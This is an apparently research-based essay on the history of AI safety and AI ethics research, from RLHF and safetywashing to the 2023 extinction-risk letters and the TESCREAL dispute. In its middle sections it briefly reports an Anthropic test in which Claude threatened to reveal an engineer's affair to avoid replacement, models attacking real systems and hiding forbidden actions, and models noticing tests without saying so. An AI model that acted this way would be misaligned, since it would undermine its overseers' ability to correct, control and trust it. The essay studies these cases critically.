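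OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mainly wanted the model to write things for them.

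The contractors preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text.

By 2022, a company could improve its product for far less money by doing alignment research than by building a bigger model. This gave companies a strong commercial reason to work on scalable oversight, which they had mostly lacked in 2016. But the training also made Ouyang and colleagues' model worse at some other language tasks, a problem they called an "alignment tax". They reduced the decline by mixing in more of the original word-prediction training.

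The word "alignment" had also come to cover much of what ethics researchers worried about. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the first work they cited on the faults of language models was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. But InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. One likely reason is that contractors ranked the answers to one prompt at a time. Bias often shows up only across many answers, so it is as hard to spot in the answers to one prompt as in a single rejection from the hiring program.

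Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and didn't claim to have captured "human values" in general.

### Theory loses standing

InstructGPT made work on existing models much easier to justify to an employer, a reviewer or a student choosing a thesis. Researchers could run an experiment, report a number and improve on it the next month. MIRI's mathematical work on ideal agents, known as agent foundations, offered no similar way to show progress. Language models also have no written list of goals to prove things about, so the technology probably hurt agent foundations as much as the companies did.

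RLHF succeeded, but it didn't solve the problems the theorists cared about, and its inventors didn't think it had. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* reports that in 2023 Christiano called RLHF a "basic solution", meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. One of these is how people can judge answers they don't understand.

Theory also had a poor reputation in universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI professor David Krueger warned Less Wrong users that unsupported claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", made established academics think the forum's users were confidently ignorant. Some people still work on theory. Alex Altair, for instance, recently recruited a small team called Dovetail to do so.

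### Anthropic and the race to build better models

In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety and research company. The founders included Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT, joined the company. Christiano instead set up a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

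The argument for doing safety research at such a company is that the most worrying behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which hardly anyone else can train or inspect. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 requires more than 100,000 specialised chips. Critics argue that the company must sell its models to pay for them, and that good models push its rivals to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), a sympathetic critic, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and that its having very good models is "not entirely a good thing."

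RLHF is the best-known case in this dispute. OpenAI used the method to train its chatbot ChatGPT, whose release set off a commercial race. In 2023 Christiano defended his earlier research on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also denied that all progress in RLHF counts as progress in alignment. A critic commenting on the essay replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment.

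The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano on the first point. About 73 per cent of the time, people preferred the full model to one trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. The $10 billion figure is a guess, though, and also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the same discussion, a participant argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

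That defence is weaker than it looks, because Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Even if he would have done the work anyway, it would still have come from within the safety researchers' circle. Academics' attempts at similar methods before 2017 are better evidence that the idea would have arrived without the safety movement. The movement probably brought it about somewhat earlier, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

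Anthropic no longer separates safety research from product work very clearly. According to its Alignment team's page, the team's researchers study the risks of AI models and also develop "the ideal persona" for Claude, the company's assistant. A pleasant and trustworthy persona is good for safety and also appeals to customers.

### Safetywashing

If the same research can make a model both safer and more capable, it's hard to tell which improvement a company is reporting. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two by checking whether models that are simply more capable also do better on safety tests.

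The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to combine these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to rank lower on safety.

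| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on oversight | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
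| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Models' scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated with their general ability about as strongly as students' math scores on the SAT and ACT correlate with each other. ETHICS therefore ranked the models much as a test of general ability would have. The same was true of about half of the safety tests, and a company could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model.

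Ren and colleagues suggest three causes, though they don't measure them: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies like to present ordinary progress as responsible, and applicants describe their work in terms that grantmakers want to hear. Open Philanthropy had worried about the last cause after the 2015 grants.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" also changed. In 2016 it meant getting good behaviour from limited human supervision. Ren and colleagues found the topic popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but less so elsewhere, and complained that people increasingly used the term for methods that improve models' mathematical ability. Companies have since begun to report GPQA scores as a standard measure of scientific ability, which supports the complaint.

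One reasonable objection to the study is that a correlation across many models can't show whether a particular technique works. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and since the two models share an architecture, greater size can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers could always compare methods on a single model, but tend to stop doing so once a test becomes popular.

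TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 69.7 per cent with capability even among models that hadn't yet had safety training. This makes it less likely that safety training alone improved the scores, and that they correlated with capability only because companies that spend more on computing also spend more on safety training.

Researchers disagree more deeply about what safety research is. Ren and colleagues would limit it to goals that researchers can distinguish from general capability by measurement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that includes projects that aim to reduce harm, even if they also make the model more useful. The narrower rule makes more sense as a guide for donors, who should avoid paying for what companies will do anyway, than as a definition of the field. A car's brakes, for example, are a safety device even though they also let people drive faster.

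The study ends by calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. Ren and colleagues use the term "alignment theory" for reasoning down from large risks to technical problems, and their example is training models on human preferences. They accept that speculation can identify possible dangers. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, so it's striking that they wanted measurement to replace the style of argument that had started the field.

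### A few donors

Outside the companies, safety research depended on very few donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. That is over twenty times Musk's 2015 gift. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so researchers the foundation turns down have few other sources of funding.

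For part of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was another very large donor. He had become a billionaire by running FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and wanted to give his fortune to causes that effective altruists favoured. The FTX Future Fund opened early that year and quickly made grants to many organisations, researchers and media projects. FTX also invested heavily in Anthropic. In November the exchange went bankrupt, the fund closed, and grantees who had planned around its money had to look for other funding.

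The fund probably expanded the agenda more than it changed its direction, because much of the money went to people who already shared the donor's concerns. Templeton's money had a similar effect on the evolutionary biologists' research. The fund's collapse made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The number of people wanting to enter the field kept growing. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on understanding how neural networks work internally, only one speciality within AI safety.

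### A field outside the universities

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how this community produces and spreads its ideas. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and analysed four of its activities. Online forums and career advisers bring people in and direct them towards jobs. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen.

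Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and government. They didn't study the AI ethics community in the same depth, so they can't show how unusual these activities are. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and jargon. The forums and forecasts are more distinctive, because someone could learn the subject, publish on it and find a job without submitting a paper to a journal.

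There were good reasons to build a field this way. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Universities also pay badly and move slowly. A typical computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which matters to people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

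Working in such a small circle also has clear drawbacks. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Friends, colleagues and partners often work for the same few organisations. Christiano, for example, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, has raised the concern that researchers in this position may mistake agreement for truth.

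Some critics compare current research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did.

Researchers at companies face different pressures. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. But companies sometimes publish alarming results on purpose. In one Anthropic test, Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Journal reviewers would probably have looked for other qualities in an experiment.

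Researchers had a much stronger case for staying outside universities in 2015 than they do now. Saphra says that academia is "not hurting for students" who want to work on safety, so researchers no longer have to choose between being taken seriously and studying the problem. The need for speed is still a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't justify avoiding criticism afterwards.

### Interpretability changes direction

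Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by working out what its parts compute, illustrates who sets research priorities. Olah's work made it one of the field's most popular subjects. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and worked on the safetywashing study, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

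Then the two best-known company teams changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and test. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell when it's being tested had influenced him.

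Anthropic's own interpretability team followed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year has turned to research that should help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of its newer tools translates a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and a second to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second network succeeds, the description must have kept much of the information. The description can still be partly wrong, because the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers check their findings by other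 methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

Lindsey gives mostly technical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

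This is fairly good evidence that the agenda follows the technology, but the technology only made the problem urgent. Anthropic's position as a company helped determine how its researchers responded. It has to approve its models for release, monitor them in use and explain their misbehaviour to the public, so a team that can help within 18 months is more useful to it than one that may explain everything in ten years. A university laboratory has no product to investigate and usually can't examine Claude's internals.

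Cammarata disagrees that the older goal was too ambitious. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they misread some early evidence. A famous unit in one image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated ideas together at random. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in that network's design, and reports that in better-designed networks at least 99 per cent of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. This is still a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and can spend months looking at individual units.

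## 2023: the public dispute over extinction risk and present harms

A few weeks after FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gebru (2022) published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which described effective altruists as an "overwhelmingly white male group" based mostly in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She wrote that their ideology was "now driving the research agenda" in AI and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

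This claim is too strong for AI as a whole, because big technology companies paid for much of the research and needed no philosophical reason to do so. It's closer to the truth for AI safety, which depended on a few donors. Some of those donors had also helped pay for the race. Open Philanthropy was a major donor to OpenAI, and FTX had invested heavily in Anthropic.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they wouldn't. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write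 shared rules for making such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed by the time the letter made the news. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, names Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them. The total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. LeCun had signed the institute's 2015 letter, but that letter asked only for research, while the 2023 letter asked companies to pause work they wanted to continue.

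The institute tried to include both camps. The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take all the jobs, and then whether they should build minds that might replace them. It recommends new regulators, independent audits, legal liability for harm, watermarks that identify synthetic media, and public money for technical safety research, but it never mentions discrimination. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause wouldn't affect systems already on the market. An employer could therefore have kept using the hiring program during a pause.

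The first footnote caused the most trouble. It lists research on AI risks alphabetically, which puts *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The institute cited both to support its claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, but Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had questioned whether language models understand anything at all.

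On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied in a statement published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. They agreed with several of the recommendations and noted that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021. But they complained, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". According to the summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms come from "people and corporations deploying automated systems", and regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

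Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Mitchell also asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", a fair question because the letter gives no measure.

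This was a good opportunity for the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had proposed in 2021, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Both sides wanted watermarks and wanted companies to answer for the harm they caused. But anyone who signed the letter also endorsed its reasons, and the four researchers objected to those reasons. In 2015 the institute had written only of "pitfalls", which each reader could interpret differently. The 2023 letter referred to "digital minds", which is much harder to interpret as a reference to biased software.

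### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't explain how AI might kill everyone, and they didn't call for any particular law, pause or research.

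That made the statement easy to sign. More than 350 people had signed on the day of its release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, also signed. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers. Other signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls this a "historic coalition" and notes that leaders from Meta had not joined it.

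Perhaps the most telling name is Eric Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In 2009 he had co-written the AAAI report that played down the chance of such outcomes. The two views are consistent, because an unlikely disaster can still deserve a great deal of preparation, but he had clearly changed his emphasis.

The organisers openly sought legitimacy. They wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a public list would let experts see how many others shared it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on Less Wrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions a person can voice without seeming extreme. Karnofsky had found in 2013 that AI researchers were afraid of looking unserious. By the summer of 2023, they could point to Hinton as a fellow researcher who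 shared the concern.

The wording still excluded some people. The press release said it was crucial to address the harms that AI already does, but the sentence itself left them out and signatories could not add them. Some researchers who work on both kinds of risk signed anyway, including the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that lesser harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Others responded with their own lists of harms. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and routine discrimination in housing and health care.

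Critics also doubted the executives' motives. An essay in The Wire Science observed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the statement while threatening to leave the European Union if its rules became too burdensome. Signing did not commit OpenAI to any action, though Altman may have been sincere about the risk of extinction.

People on both sides still signed some of the same texts. Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT, all supported a 2023 statement on AI harms and policy published by FAccT. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* also lists researchers from Google DeepMind among the supporters. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared the statement along with a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

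In an October letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice called for three US policies to address "Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The institute had moved towards its critics' priorities within seven months of their reply, and no new technology explains the change in wording. One letter is weak evidence, but it suggests that public criticism can change how a campaign frames its demands.

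### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru meanwhile developed her case against the people building advanced AI with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Longtermists believe that how people's actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres's paper came out in the journal First Monday in 2024, but their acronym, TESCREAL, was already circulating in 2023. It stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that posthuman minds will spread through space, singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and the rationalists are the community around Less Wrong.

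DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the argument as an answer to the question of why so many companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what a human mind can. It has roughly four steps:

1. AGI is not an obvious goal for AI research, so its popularity needs explaining.
2. Many of the people who founded, funded or led the effort belong to one or more of the seven movements.
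3. Those movements grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century campaign to improve the human stock by influencing who had children.
4. Eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the AGI movement. Its members therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and they use words such as "safety" to escape accountability.

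The evidence is mostly about people and their connections. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's distinction between two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control breeding across whole populations, and the second relies on genetic technology and parents' choices. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence.

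Torres also uses Bostrom as an example of the overlap between the movements. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes Bostrom as a founder of longtermism whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres said that tracing such connections for one name after another made the paper unmanageable, "hence the acronym was born". This part of the argument is sound for the early years, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came from the Extropians' email list and effective altruists later funded their institutes.

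In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the agreement a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats about voting and free speech. But Brennan objects to inferring that anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs holds them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is far more than the pause letter asked for.

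Gebru and Torres can partly answer this objection. According to Globaia, which has turned the paper into a dataset, they acknowledge that not everyone in these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection. But the more exceptions they allow, the less one can infer about a person's aims from their membership in one movement.

The other common reply is that the critics judge ideas by their origins. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls this the genetic fallacy and compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. Another post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces the critics' own rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. The same objection applies to this post, since the origins of the critics' rhetoric are little evidence of whether they are right.

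Still, the fourth step is a claim about the present and could be true whatever Huxley believed. To support it, Gebru and Torres would need to show that people with these beliefs build more harmful products than other people do. The harms they care about don't seem to require the beliefs. The makers of the hiring program may never have heard of transhumanism, and *Gender Shades* found its worst errors in ordinary commercial software. The argument better explains why a few founders wanted AGI than why the resulting systems discriminate.

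### Religion and politics as grounds for exclusion

In 2023, people on each side of the AI dispute accused the other side of having either religious or political ambitions. The Edinburgh anatomists had made both accusations against phrenologists.

Critics of extinction research compared it to a religion. Torres has called TESCREAL a "new, secular religion" whose believers intend to build their own heaven. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in July 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison has some basis in the field's history, since a small circle with its own forums and vocabulary did predict an event that would end the world, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the prediction is wrong. Gebru similarly rejected the field's name by putting "AI safety" in quotation marks.

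The dispute spread quickly. Within days of the pause letter, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many of the letter's supporters were longtermists and that critics traced longtermism to eugenics. The article did not address whether six months would have been long enough to write any safety rules.

Critics usually accused ethics researchers of being political. Pirate Wires' *Robots Are Racist* puts "AI ethicist" in quotation marks, says Gebru thinks AGI is "a white supremacist fantasy", and attributes her influence to press favouritism. Pirate Wires is a technology publication that doesn't speak for safety researchers, and its writer was also sarcastic about whether AI safety was a field.

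The Effective Altruism Forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* calls Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell unfair, praises their work and says they ought to be natural allies. But it groups them under "AI 4 Social Justice", the name of a cause, even though Gebru had run a research team at Google and co-written *Gender Shades*. A safety researcher who read the post would learn to think of her as an activist to win over, and might not think to look up her methods.

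### Testing the distraction argument

The most common objection to the May statement was that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is one of the few pieces to explain how this might happen. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

In testable form, the argument is that when extinction risk gets more attention, present harms get less attention or money than they otherwise would have. The comparison has to be with what they otherwise would have received, not with what they received before, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* adds that two worries can be substitutes, so that one displaces the other, or complements,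 so that someone who starts to worry about one aspect of AI becomes more interested in the rest.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

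Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average change in ratings among people who had read about catastrophe, compared with the control group. "Unclear" marks changes that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

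| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

If the stories had distracted people, the last three rows should show falls, but only one figure fell. That fall was very close to the threshold, so it was worth checking, but it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they had read, people in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

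This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias, but weaker evidence against what most critics had in mind. Participants read five short items once, whereas the public has had years of coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, but foundations and senators' staff have to divide limited money and time. Hoes was careful when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

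Grunewald, who works in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the safety side, examined money and policy in the 2023 forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI*. Ford Foundation grants to two ethics groups grew, whereas they should have shrunk or at least stalled if extinction risk had drawn money away from such groups. The foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

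These are only a few grants, and foundations may have planned some of them before the spring. Ethics groups might also have raised even more without the competition. Grunewald admits that his analysis of Google searches has a similar weakness, because it relies on a simple model of what drives interest in AI. The model linked higher interest in extinction risk to slightly lower interest in copyright and slightly higher interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. He found no effect for most topics.

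He found more support for the critics in the British government's AI safety summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes how Open Philanthropy paid for AI staff in congressional offices, and quotes one person who called the money for such posts "overwhelmingly lopsided". This funding is probably the best evidence for the distraction argument, because those staff help decide what a legislator reads. But extra staff for one subject doesn't necessarily mean less time for another. Senator Cory Booker told Politico that he was more concerned about AI already in use, and his first example was software that selects résumés.

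Oddly, many technology executives also made the argument. Nick Clegg of Meta warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of time. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of using future threats to avoid questions about current harm. Some certainly could do so, but others found it just as convenient to avoid questions about future models by pointing to current harms.

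Later studies have approached the question only indirectly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction are a rather weak distraction from present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas that worried them most out of 24, which forced them to choose between risks in a way that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings had not. No area was chosen by more than 27 per cent of the experts, and the top five included cyberattacks, concentration of power and disinformation. The experts hadn't settled on one camp's list, but a single survey can't show what they would have chosen without the 2023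 statements.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. A better test would follow a fixed budget, such as a research agency's annual spending on AI, and check what shrank when work on extinction risk grew.

### Which problems gained standing

Extinction risk gained the most attention. Within months of the May statement, officials were discussing it in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and the president of the European Commission raised it in a speech to the European Parliament. Much of this was due to the technology itself. Both public texts appeared less than three months after GPT-4, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think ChatGPT explains the growth of both investment and worry better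 than campaigning by the people who were worried. But GPT-4 alone couldn't have made extinction risk a respectable subject, because many people who used it saw only a better chatbot. Politicians needed the backing of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies to take the subject seriously without risking their credibility.

Research on discrimination doesn't seem to have lost standing, at least with the foundations that funded it. Problems that neither camp focused on may have fared worse. The dispute over "present harms" and "extinction" left little room to discuss the lasting effects of current systems, which Prunkl and Whittlestone had already considered neglected in 2020.

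It's hard to find a specific technical problem within these broad subjects that gained or lost attention because of the dispute. The one-sentence statement gave researchers nothing to work on, and the pause letter mostly listed policies. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, also found hardly any systematic treatment of the critics' case against extinction risk in academic journals. Critics had made that case mainly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, where a writer could win the argument without proposing an experiment.

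## 2020 to 2025: how separate the safety and ethics literatures are

Fairly few people argued in public about extinction and present harms in 2023, but most researchers in both fields wrote papers, and the author lists show who worked with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used these lists to measure the split between the fields. They concluded that the two fields are deeply insular and that a few people connect them, though their data show a milder split than that.

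### Counting co-authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the main meetings on machine learning and language processing. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, though two of the largest conferences hadn't yet published their official 2025 proceedings.

They listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The keywords matched many irrelevant papers, so the researchers used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which removed almost half of the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

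Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers with only safety keywords were "pure" safety, those with only ethics keywords were "pure" ethics, and the rest were "mixed". Each author's score was the same ratio for all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
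| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

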